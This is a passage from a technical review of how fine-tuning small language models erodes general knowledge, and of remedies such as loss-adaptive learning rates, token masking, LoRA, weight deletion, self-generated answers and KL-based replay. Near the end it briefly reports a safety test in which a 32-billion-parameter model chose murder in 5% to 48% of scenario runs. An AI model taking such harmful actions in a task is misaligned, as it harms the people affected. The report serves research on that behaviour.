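Some knowledge is lost. In OLMo 2 1B, removing the largest direction after 400 steps of training on invented people still left recall of the old facts 17 points below its original level. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* attributes the slow decline to changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and don't reverse. Luo and colleagues also observed a late decline in internal representations, and replay did not fully protect facts about invented people. Both findings point to real loss.

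No recovery method can overcome the capacity limit that Marek and colleagues describe, and the models that recovered best in these studies probably had spare capacity.

Both explanations can therefore be true of the same model. A shift in its default output seems to come early and to be largely reversible, while lasting damage builds up more slowly. The amount of each has to be measured for each fine-tuning run.

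### Testing one's own model

These steps separate the two kinds of damage in a small model fine-tuned on a narrow task.

1. Before fine-tuning, collect several hundred facts that the base model gets right and a similar number that it gets wrong. Divide the known facts into a retraining set and a test set, and write a plausible false version of each test fact. Set aside some general text as well.

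2. After fine-tuning, plot the rise in general loss by position in the text, and compare the probabilities of the true and false versions. If the loss rises mainly in the first tokens and the true versions keep their advantage, the model's expectations have probably changed more than its knowledge.

3. Put a few ordinary paragraphs, or a few questions with answers, before each test question. Give the base model the same prompts, since a better prompt may help it too.

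4. Retrain a copy briefly on the retraining set at a low learning rate, making sure that none of the test facts appear in it. If the test facts return, the model still had them. The facts that the base model never knew serve as a control, because any improvement on those must come from better guessing or a better answer format.

5. To test general prediction, find a checkpoint from earlier in the base model's pretraining with the same general loss as the fine-tuned model. Train both on the same general text at the same learning rate. If the fine-tuned model gets back to the base model's loss much sooner, it has kept much of what the later pretraining taught it. The comparison is only approximate if the checkpoint comes from a stage with a much higher learning rate.

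6. Remove the largest singular direction from each matrix's change, and try random directions of the same size as a control. If only the first edit lowers the general loss, a shared shift caused part of the rise.

If the test facts stay lost throughout, and the fine-tuned model recovers no faster than the earlier checkpoint, it has probably overwritten the information.

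## Do gentler or smaller updates avoid the trade-off?

Gentler updates can reduce forgetting at equal task performance, but only up to a point, and some methods that seem to protect a model do so mainly because it learns less of the new task. The methods in this section change how far each step moves the weights, which training tokens count, which weights can change, or where the training answers come from, without adding general text to the training data. Most of the experiments used models with at least a billion parameters and measured forgetting with benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about general perplexity in very small models.

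### Lower learning rates

Marek and colleagues took 6-million-parameter models pretrained on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish at a range of learning rates, stopping each one at the same Spanish loss. Models trained at lower rates forgot less English, but each further reduction helped less and required more steps. Once the rate was low, halving it doubled the number of steps without changing the results.

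The one-step formula from earlier explains this pattern. With steps half as large, the model needs twice as many, so the total damage from the overlap term stays about the same while the total from the curvature term shrinks. A lower rate improves the trade-off only until the curvature term is negligible, because it can't remove the overlap damage, which comes from the path the weights take.

### Slowing down when the loss is high

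*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proposes FINCH, a schedule that takes small steps while the model is still bad at the new task and larger ones as it improves:

learning rate = min(base rate / √(average loss + ε), maximum rate)

The running average gives each new batch a weight of 10%, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. When the loss falls from 4 nats to 0.25, the learning rate quadruples, unless it reaches the maximum first.

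The schedule comes from this bound on how much one step can raise the loss on old material, where η is the learning rate and L is the loss on the current batch:

rise in old loss ≤ C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

To derive the bound, the paper first puts an upper limit on how much a step of a given length can change the log-probability of each old text, and then on the length of the step. The gradient at each token depends on the difference between the model's probabilities and the target's. By Pinsker's inequality, this difference is at most the square root of twice their KL divergence. The KL divergence is never larger than the loss, so the gradient is at most a constant times √L. Dividing the learning rate by √L therefore makes the first term of the bound the same at every step.

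The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales gradients by their recent size. A high loss therefore lengthens the steps much less than the proof assumes. The bound is a reason to try the schedule, but it doesn't fully explain why the schedule works.

The paper reports fine-tuning Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on chemistry questions, instructions in Galician, and facts about invented authors. Forgetting is the average change on four general benchmarks, in percentage points. The Galician score is how often a judge preferred the fine-tuned model's Galician to the base model's, adjusted for ties.

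| Model and task | Task score: standard | Task score: FINCH | Task score: low fixed rate | Forgetting: standard | Forgetting: FINCH | Forgetting: low fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, facts | 83.5 | 83.3 | 65.8 | −9.6 | +0.1 | −1.5 |
| Qwen, chemistry | 62.5 | 65.0 | 56.7 | −10.9 | −1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen, Galician | 89.0 | 90.0 | 77.5 | −14.3 | −2.4 | −0.7 |
| Llama, facts | 83.3 | 84.3 | 69.5 | −9.0 | −1.2 | −1.4 |
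| Llama, chemistry | 55.8 | 56.7 | 51.7 | −9.6 | +1.7 | −0.1 |
| Llama, Galician | 97.0 | 98.5 | 94.0 | −8.5 | −0.5 | −1.8 |

Standard fine-tuning lost 61.9 points in total and FINCH lost 3.9, which is the 93% reduction the paper reports. In these totals, gains in some settings offset losses in others, but counting only the losses still gives a 91% reduction. FINCH's task accuracy was 0.2 points lower than standard fine-tuning's in one setting and 0.9 to 2.5 points higher in the other five. On these results, FINCH clearly improves the trade-off.

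The comparison with a low fixed learning rate is less convincing. Each method made at most five passes through the data, but by Marek and colleagues' rule a much lower rate needs proportionally more passes. The paper also shows standard fine-tuning at only two rates for each task, the one with the best task score and one chosen for low forgetting. A rate between them might have come closer to FINCH's results.

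Arithmetic could also cause a problem for FINCH that these tasks don't. If the loss covers only the answer digits, it falls almost to zero once the model can add, so FINCH trains at its maximum rate when further training is no longer useful. It would then be more important than usual to stop soon after accuracy levels off. If the loss also covers the random digits of the question, the loss can't fall much below 1.1 nats per token in the format shown earlier, so the rate would hardly rise.

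### Leaving out surprising tokens

Fine-tuning can also skip difficult tokens instead of taking smaller steps on them. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) ran the model once over the training answers before fine-tuning and excluded every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4) from the training loss. This masked just under a quarter of the tokens.

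The table shows their results for Gemma 2 2B, an instruction-tuned model with 2 billion parameters, after LoRA fine-tuning on short Python programs or competition mathematics. The figures are percentage changes from the original model's scores.

| Training answers | Python: new task | Python: other tasks | Mathematics: new task | Mathematics: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers, all tokens | −21.8% | −38.2% | −22.8% | −36.7% |
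| Reference answers, surprising tokens masked | 0.0% | +0.4% | +7.8% | −2.9% |
| The model's own correct answers | +5.7% | −8.1% | +9.1% | −1.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse even at the task it was trained on, so it is a weak baseline. The Python result with masking isn't evidence of a better trade-off, because the model didn't forget anything but didn't learn the task either. The mathematics result is better evidence, because the model improved at the task and lost little elsewhere.

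Wu and colleagues attribute the effect to smaller weight changes. Surprising tokens have a high loss and produce large updates, and without them the Gemma model's weights moved less than a tenth as far (0.45 instead of 5.69). Much of the damage came from the roughly 6% of tokens with a probability below one in a thousand. Masking only those reduced the performance drop on other tasks from 38.2% to 2.9%.

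How far the weights move explains only part of the forgetting. In Llama 3 8B, strong weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) kept the weights about as close to the original as masking did. But scores on other tasks still fell by 11%, whereas they rose by 2% with masking. In the Gemma experiment, masking a random quarter of the tokens reduced the performance loss on other tasks to 8.6%, which is odd because it leaves most of the surprising tokens in place.

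Masking fails when the surprising tokens are the ones the model needs to learn. In the FINCH experiments on invented authors, Qwen3-4B scored 53.8% with masking, compared with 53.5% before fine-tuning and 83.5% with standard fine-tuning. Higher thresholds let the model learn more, but it then forgot roughly as much as with standard fine-tuning. Masking would probably fail on three-digit addition too. A base model that can't add gives each possible answer digit a probability of roughly 1/10, so a threshold of 0.4 would mask nearly the whole answer.

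### LoRA

LoRA limits which changes to the weights are possible. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

new matrix = W + (α / r) × B × A

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its scale. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. Training adjusts r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. With a rank of 16, that is 0.8% as many for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but 12.5% as many for a 256 by 256 matrix, as in a very small model, so the same rank is a much weaker restriction there.

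In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B, choosing a suitable learning rate for each. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and averaged 54.5% on three general benchmarks. With LoRA at rank 256, the model solved 22.4% and averaged 61.7%.

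That difference could simply mean that LoRA had done less training, so the researchers also compared the methods at equal task performance. On code, LoRA forgot less at a given score. On mathematical text, the two methods forgot roughly the same amount at scores both reached, but full fine-tuning went on to higher scores without forgetting more. On mathematics questions with answers, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off. Raising LoRA's rank generally made the model learn more and forget more, so changing the rank mostly trades one for the other.

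LoRA has a clearer advantage in the FINCH experiments. It lost 36.4 points across the six settings, against 61.9 for full fine-tuning, and its task scores were within 3 points of full fine-tuning's in all but one setting. The exception was Qwen on chemistry questions, which scored 10.8 points lower with LoRA.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* used both methods to train a small model, RoBERTa-base (a relative of BERT), on six classification tasks until they reached about the same accuracy. It then measured how well the trained models filled in missing words in a sample of pretraining text, which is close to measuring general loss. Full fine-tuning damaged this ability more than LoRA did for all six tasks.

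In 2026, Marek and colleagues found the opposite in a 205-million-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematical text, where LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, while the FINCH experiments tried LoRA only at rates at least 20 times as high. A rate that is too low for LoRA could explain why it learned less, but it doesn't readily explain why it forgot more.

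*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* identifies one way that LoRA can do extra damage. LoRA often gives a weight matrix strong new directions that resemble none of the original ones. The paper calls these intruder dimensions, and full fine-tuning almost never produces them. Shrinking them after training substantially improved predictions of pretraining text and barely reduced task performance. Among models trained with different α values and learning rates, those that generalised best had the fewest intruder dimensions. It is unknown whether intruder dimensions caused the result in the 205-million-parameter model, but LoRA evidently doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

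*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) restricts LoRA further by penalizing changes to the weights, with a larger penalty for weights that the model's earlier abilities seem to depend on more. Accuracy on earlier tasks was about 4 percentage points higher than with plain LoRA. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further, but the model then learned less, or learned more slowly. The method also needs some data that represent the earlier abilities, although it doesn't train on those data.

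### Deleting weights

Deletion Tuning changes even less of the model. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, teach a model new tasks only by setting some of its weights to zero. They choose from one matrix in each layer, the gate projection, which controls how strongly the layer's internal units respond. Each weight in it gets a trainable score G, and during training the model uses:

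weight × 1 / (1 + e^(−αG))

The second factor lies between 0 and 1. The researchers raise α during training so that the factor moves towards 0 or 1. When training ends, weights with positive scores keep their original values and the rest become zero. In their main experiments, this deleted less than 0.05% of all the model's weights.

They tested it mostly with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. These are the results on school mathematics problems:

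| Model | Before training | All weights trained | Deletion Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1.2% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3B | 53.5% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama 8B | 60.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |

The 1-billion-parameter model's starting score is so low that part of its gain may come from learning the expected answer format. Deletion Tuning also scored lower than full training in a 500-million-parameter Qwen model (17.6% against 19.0%), so it seems to work less well in small models.

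With Deletion Tuning, average accuracy on six older benchmarks stayed within one point of the original at all three Llama sizes. Training all the weights lowered it by 1.3 to 3.1 points, and the other methods lowered it by up to 5.4. The 8-billion-parameter model learned the new task equally well with Deletion Tuning and with full training, so Deletion Tuning improved the trade-off at that size. The smallest model learned less of the new task with Deletion Tuning, which may account for some of its better retention.

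The small number of changed weights doesn't explain the result. Lu and colleagues also trained a random 0.05% of the weights, letting them take any value, and those models forgot more. The researchers suggest that deletion limits forgetting because it can only remove weights, not enlarge them. But they measured forgetting only after reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning on sums.

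### Training on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning may be gentler than ordinary fine-tuning because it trains a model on its own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs from each method. Scores on older benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned through reinforcement learning, but they fell substantially with ordinary fine-tuning on answers from other sources.

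Their explanation is that a question often has many acceptable answers, and training a model on its own correct answers favours the ones that were already likely. Suppose a model gives three correct wordings probabilities of 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and the remaining 0.60 goes to wrong answers. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling gives 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025. The KL divergence from this new distribution to the original is −ln 0.40, or 0.92 nats, which is the smallest possible for a distribution that is always correct. Training on a textbook that always uses the third wording also makes the model always correct, but the divergence is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats.

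To test whether the source of the answers was what mattered, the researchers tried reinforcement learning that trained the model only on its own correct answers. This preserved old abilities about as well as the full version. A method that used both good and bad answers from other models caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the KL divergence from the base model to the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. In the classifier, changes in the weights were much poorer predictors. The researchers could also calculate the correct labels closest to the original classifier's predictions, and ordinary training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's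 advantage comes from which answers the model learns, and it is only one way to find them.

The study's image classifier had only three layers, but its smallest language model had 3 billion parameters. Evidence from smaller language models is partial. Training Wu and colleagues' Gemma model on its own correct answers did far less damage than training it on the reference answers, and it improved performance on both new tasks. Lu and colleagues' results show that reinforcement learning on all the weights of a 1-billion-parameter model can still cause forgetting, although they did not compare it with ordinary fine-tuning.

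This advantage can only be small when the model answers a sum without showing its working, because only one answer is correct. If the base model gives that answer a probability of one in 10,000, any model that always gets it right is 9.2 nats from the base model on that question, however it was trained. The base model would also need about 10,000 attempts to produce one correct answer to learn from. The method can help more when the model writes out its working, because there are many correct ways to reach the same sum.

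## Does training on some general text avoid the trade-off?

Including general text in fine-tuning avoids most of the trade-off, provided that the model has spare capacity and the text exercises the abilities one wants to keep. Gentler updates still leave the general loss out of what training tries to reduce. Replay adds it:

total loss = task loss + λ × replay loss

The number λ sets how much the general text counts. In the earlier model with two weights, training on the task alone ended at a = b = 0.5, with a general loss of 1.26. If the replay loss is the general loss and λ is 0.1, training instead ends at a ≈ 0.01 and b ≈ 0.98. The task loss is still almost zero, and the general loss is 0.05. This is how Bethune and colleagues could prevent most of the forgetting with 1% general text.

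### Predicting the text or preserving the predictions

Marek and colleagues compare two losses on the replayed text. The first is the ordinary loss, which trains the model to predict the text. The second is the KL divergence from the base model's predictions to the fine-tuned model's, which trains the model to keep its old predictions.

If the base model wrote the text, the two agree on average. At each position, the ordinary loss raises the logit of the token that came next by 1 minus its current probability, and lowers every other logit by that token's probability. The KL loss moves each logit by the base model's probability minus the current one. Here are the pushes for the three-token base model from earlier, before fine-tuning has changed anything:

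| Next token in the replayed text | How often the base model writes it | Push on "the" | Push on "a" | Push on "his" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50% | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| a | 30% | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| his | 20% | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Average with the ordinary loss | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any token, with the KL loss | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even before fine-tuning has changed the model, the ordinary loss pushes it in directions that vary from token to token, and these pushes cancel only over many tokens. The KL loss avoids this noise because it uses all the base model's probabilities at once. If fine-tuning then changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, both losses push by +0.2, −0.2 and 0 on average.

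The ordinary loss and the KL loss no longer have the same effect when the text comes from a different source. If "his" is the next word half the time in the new text, the ordinary loss trains the model to expect "his" more often, while the KL loss still does not change an undamaged model.

### Text from the model itself

When the pretraining data is unavailable, a language model can generate its own replay text. Marek and colleagues prompted a frozen copy of the base model with only a start-of-text marker and sampled from its unaltered probabilities until the text reached a fixed length.

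The test used a 205-million-parameter model, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages and then fine-tuned on mathematical text. With λ set to 10, the KL loss led to the least forgetting, whether the replay text was real or generated. The ordinary loss led to only slightly more forgetting.

Their second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. Such models are usually trained to write only the assistant's replies, so they may be poor at generating users' questions. But when the researchers prompted the model with only the start-of-text marker, it produced text much like pretraining data, including the opening of an article on a clinical trial and some Python code.

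The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. As a substitute for Llama's unreleased pretraining data, they tried data from another model, OLMo 3. The KL loss almost eliminated forgetting with either the substitute or the generated text. Training on the substitute text with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than using no replay.

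Marek and colleagues suggest that predicting the substitute text forced the model to learn another unfamiliar distribution. The KL loss is therefore safer when the model's pretraining data is unknown.

In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, Bansal and Sanghavi (2026) used generated text with the ordinary loss. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on about 400,000 math questions with answers and compared several ways to limit forgetting. The last column averages the commonsense and reasoning scores with those from two other benchmarks.

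| Method | School mathematics | Commonsense | Difficult reasoning | Average of older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.6% | 50.4% | 25.6% | 29.5% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 29.5% | 40.9% | 11.5% | 23.6% |
| Replay of generated text | 29.3% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 28.2% |
| Replay of pretraining text | 15.1% | 46.7% | 10.7% | 24.7% |
| Adding the base model's own answers to the mathematics questions | 19.7% | 43.0% | 14.8% | 25.1% |
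| LoRA | 20.2% | 48.4% | 21.9% | 28.2% |
| Penalty on weight changes | 28.4% | 47.4% | 18.9% | 27.3% |
| Averaging the weights before and after | 14.6% | 45.5% | 19.6% | 26.8% |

Replaying generated text prevented nearly four fifths of the fall in the average and barely reduced performance in mathematics. LoRA prevented as much of the fall, but the model learned far less. Adding the base model's own answers made results worse because most of them were wrong, so the model trained on conflicting answers to the same questions.

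Replaying real pretraining text did surprisingly badly, and Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that web text is too noisy. But real and generated text preserved commonsense performance equally well, and nearly all the difference in the average comes from the reasoning test. The researchers didn't measure general loss, so their result doesn't show that generated text is better for preserving general prediction.

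The amounts of text also differed: pretraining text was mixed in one to one with the mathematics examples, while the result for generated text comes from the best of four ratios, one generated sample for every two mathematics examples. With generated text at one to one, the model scored 26.0% in mathematics and 27.4% on older abilities, still better than with pretraining text. With only one generated sample for every ten mathematics examples, it scored 28.4% and 27.6%. With two generated samples for every mathematics example, its mathematics score fell to 22.5%, probably because the number of training steps was fixed and generated text took up two thirds of the data.

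### When replay protects the wrong thing

Replay directly trains only the model's predictions on the replayed text, and other predictions benefit only through the shared weights. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) shows how much the choice of text matters. The researchers taught new facts to three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using 9,600 short questions and answers from each of two fields. Without replay, the models began to answer everything briefly. On an instruction-following test, their median response fell from 190 words to 20.

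The researchers applied the same KL loss to different texts. Forgetting is the average decline on five benchmarks, and learning is the rise in the share of questions about the new facts that the models answered correctly, both in percentage points:

| Text for the KL loss | Learning | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| The new answers themselves | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Text generated from a start-of-text marker | 15.6 | 9.2 |
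| The original model's answers to general instructions | 15.5 | 2.4 |

Text generated from a bare marker contains few conversations, so training on it did less to preserve how these models respond to users. Ordinary text should be the better choice for a base model judged by its perplexity on web pages, because forgetting will be measured on that kind of text.

Forgetting also depended on where the replayed answers came from. With the ordinary loss, Shi and colleagues measured 3.1 points of forgetting when they replayed the model's own answers and 7.5 points when they replayed answers to the same instructions from people or other models. Switching to the KL loss on the model's own answers reduced forgetting by only another 0.7 points.

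Jain and colleagues saw a similar effect in small letter-counting models, some of which they fine-tuned with 50%, 10% or 0.1% of the pretraining data mixed in. The models lost more of their ability to count a's when problems about a's were rare in the data. A large share of replay data helps little if few of its examples use the ability in question.

### Matching softened predictions

Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient LLMs*, add no general text. Their method, Ambient SFT, softens both models' predictions by dividing the logits by a temperature, then applies a KL loss to the fine-tuning examples. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

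The idea is to trust the base model only roughly, since it is worse at the new task. For any given context, the KL divergence between the softened predictions of the base model and an ideal fine-tuned model is at most:

Δ² / (8T²)

Δ is the largest difference between the ideal model's logit and the base model's for any token, minus the smallest. Doubling the temperature cuts this limit to a quarter, so the base model's mistakes matter less. The method uses the plain KL loss at a temperature of 1 and approaches standard fine-tuning as the temperature goes to infinity.

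These are some results for Qwen3-1.7B after fine-tuning on about 20,000 instructions with answers, with each version of the KL loss at its best settings:

| Method | Following instructions | Competition mathematics | Trivia | Difficult reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.9% | 33.8% | 45.6% | 54.2% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 58.8% | 24.3% | 36.3% | 45.2% |
| KL loss at a temperature of 1 | 49.2% | 35.1% | 43.8% | 52.8% |
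| Ambient SFT | 52.3% | 40.4% | 43.8% | 53.3% |

Ambient SFT caused much less forgetting than standard fine-tuning, but the model also learned less about following instructions. Softening improved on the plain KL loss, although most of the protection came from having a KL loss at all.

Daras and colleagues compared different numbers of passes over ten times as much data. Standard fine-tuning scored 71.0% on instructions after two passes and 80.8% after six, while its mathematics score fell from 37.3% to 30.0%. Over the same passes, Ambient SFT's instruction score rose from 63.8% to 73.4%, and its other scores stayed within about two points. The model seems to learn more slowly with Ambient SFT but retain more of its existing knowledge.

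A KL loss on the training examples worked much better here than in Shi and colleagues' experiment, where it prevented only about a quarter of the forgetting. This is probably because the instructions came from 21 varied sources and exercised many of the model's abilities, whereas the short factual answers exercised few. Sums are even narrower, and softened predictions for digits contain almost no information about how the model should continue ordinary prose. Ambient SFT alone would therefore probably do little to limit the rise in general perplexity from training on addition.

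### Replay can help the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also make a model better at what it is being fine-tuned on. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web pages and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. They shortened pretraining to make room for replay, so the total number of training steps stayed the same.

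With the best share of replay, the models reached a lower loss on new examples of the target text. To match that loss without replay, they would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code. Replay also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by up to 4.5% on web navigation and 2% on questions in Basque.

This result may not conflict with Bansal and Sanghavi's, where replaying pretraining text halved the mathematics score. Their replay took steps away from training on mathematics, while Kotha and Liang's took steps away from pretraining. A fair test of replay has to keep the amount of training on the new task the same.

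Kotha and Liang offer two explanations for the benefit. Replay slightly reduces an instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and it may limit overfitting to a small dataset. A model trained on freshly generated sums is unlikely to overfit much, so replay may not make it any better at addition.

### Putting the task into pretraining

The opposite approach is to put some of the task data into pretraining. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1-billion-parameter models with three specialised datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs. They replaced up to 5% of the 200 billion pretraining tokens with one of these datasets, repeating it as needed, and then fine-tuned on the same dataset.

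The early exposure hardly affected general loss during pretraining. After fine-tuning, models with this exposure had lower losses on both specialised and general text than models that had seen the specialised data only in fine-tuning. The loss on specialised text was only 0.8% to 2.0% lower, but an ordinary model needed 1.75 times as much pretraining to match it on the music data. The models with early exposure also forgot less, which Baek and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning having to change them less.

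On the music data, models with early exposure and no replay had a lower loss than models without early exposure whose fine-tuning data included 10% or 20% general text. This comparison covers only the loss on music, so it doesn't show which approach forgets less.

Small datasets limit the method because the model repeats them too many times. With 30 million tokens of music, it was better to add the data only in the last tenth of pretraining, and with 3 million the model overfitted even then. The best share of specialized data also depends on the length of pretraining. A 10% share worked best for short runs, but 2% to 5% worked best by 200 billion tokens.

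A program that generates sums largely avoids this problem, and people who pretrain their own small models can easily add its output to the pretraining data. They may then not need to fine-tune at all. Anyone starting from a downloaded model doesn't have this option, because the model has already been pretrained.

### The price of replay

Replay takes extra computation. If a fraction ρ of the training steps use general text, the run needs 1 / (1 − ρ) times as many steps to include the same amount of task training. That is about 1% more when ρ is 1%, and twice as many when ρ is 50%.

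Marek and colleagues usually made each replay batch a quarter the size of the task batch, so the ordinary loss adds about 25% to the computation. The KL loss adds about 33%, because the frozen base model also has to run a forward pass on the replay text, which takes roughly half the computation of a backward pass. Generating the text takes further computation, but one can do it once and reuse the result.

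Raising the learning rate can recover some of this time. When Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to small English models, replay let them use high learning rates without the forgetting that these otherwise cause. The models reached the target loss sooner than they did at low learning rates.

λ needs care as well. In the two-weight example, raising it from 0.1 to 10 reduces the final general loss from 0.05 to 0.01, but leaves a quarter of the original task loss. Values from different papers aren't comparable, because some researchers average the replay loss over tokens and others add it up.

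In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and other models an invented verb, "blorked", using ten sentence templates filled with a few nouns. To limit forgetting, they included in each update a KL loss on 100 random sentences from a collection of 10,000, mostly from Wikipedia. They tried values of λ from 1 to 5,000 and learning rates from a billionth to a thousandth, and chose the pair that gave the lowest loss on passive sentences with the new verb. Because they chose the pair by how well the models learned the verb, it may not minimize forgetting.

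They also reversed the KL divergence, measuring it from the fine-tuned model to the base model. This penalises a model more heavily for raising the probability of tokens that were unlikely under the base model. Suppose fine-tuning on sums raises the total probability of digits in a sentence from 0.1% to 10%, with all other proportions unchanged. The usual KL divergence is 0.10 nats and the reversed one is 0.37. The reversed form could therefore help prevent stray digits, but the usual form corresponds more closely to the rise in general loss.

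Replay also works better during fine-tuning than afterwards. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to avoid harmful actions and used its own responses to unrelated prompts as replay. Mixing in these responses from the start preserved the model's score on difficult science questions, and the model committed murder in about 5% of runs of a test scenario. Adding replay afterwards, without the new task, restored the science score, but the murder rate was 48%. The two runs differed in other ways too, so the exact gap is uncertain.

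Replay can steer training towards weights that work well for both kinds of text, but only if the model is large enough for such weights to exist. No choice of λ avoids the trade-off in a model with no spare capacity, like the most heavily pretrained one in Marek and colleagues' Spanish experiment.
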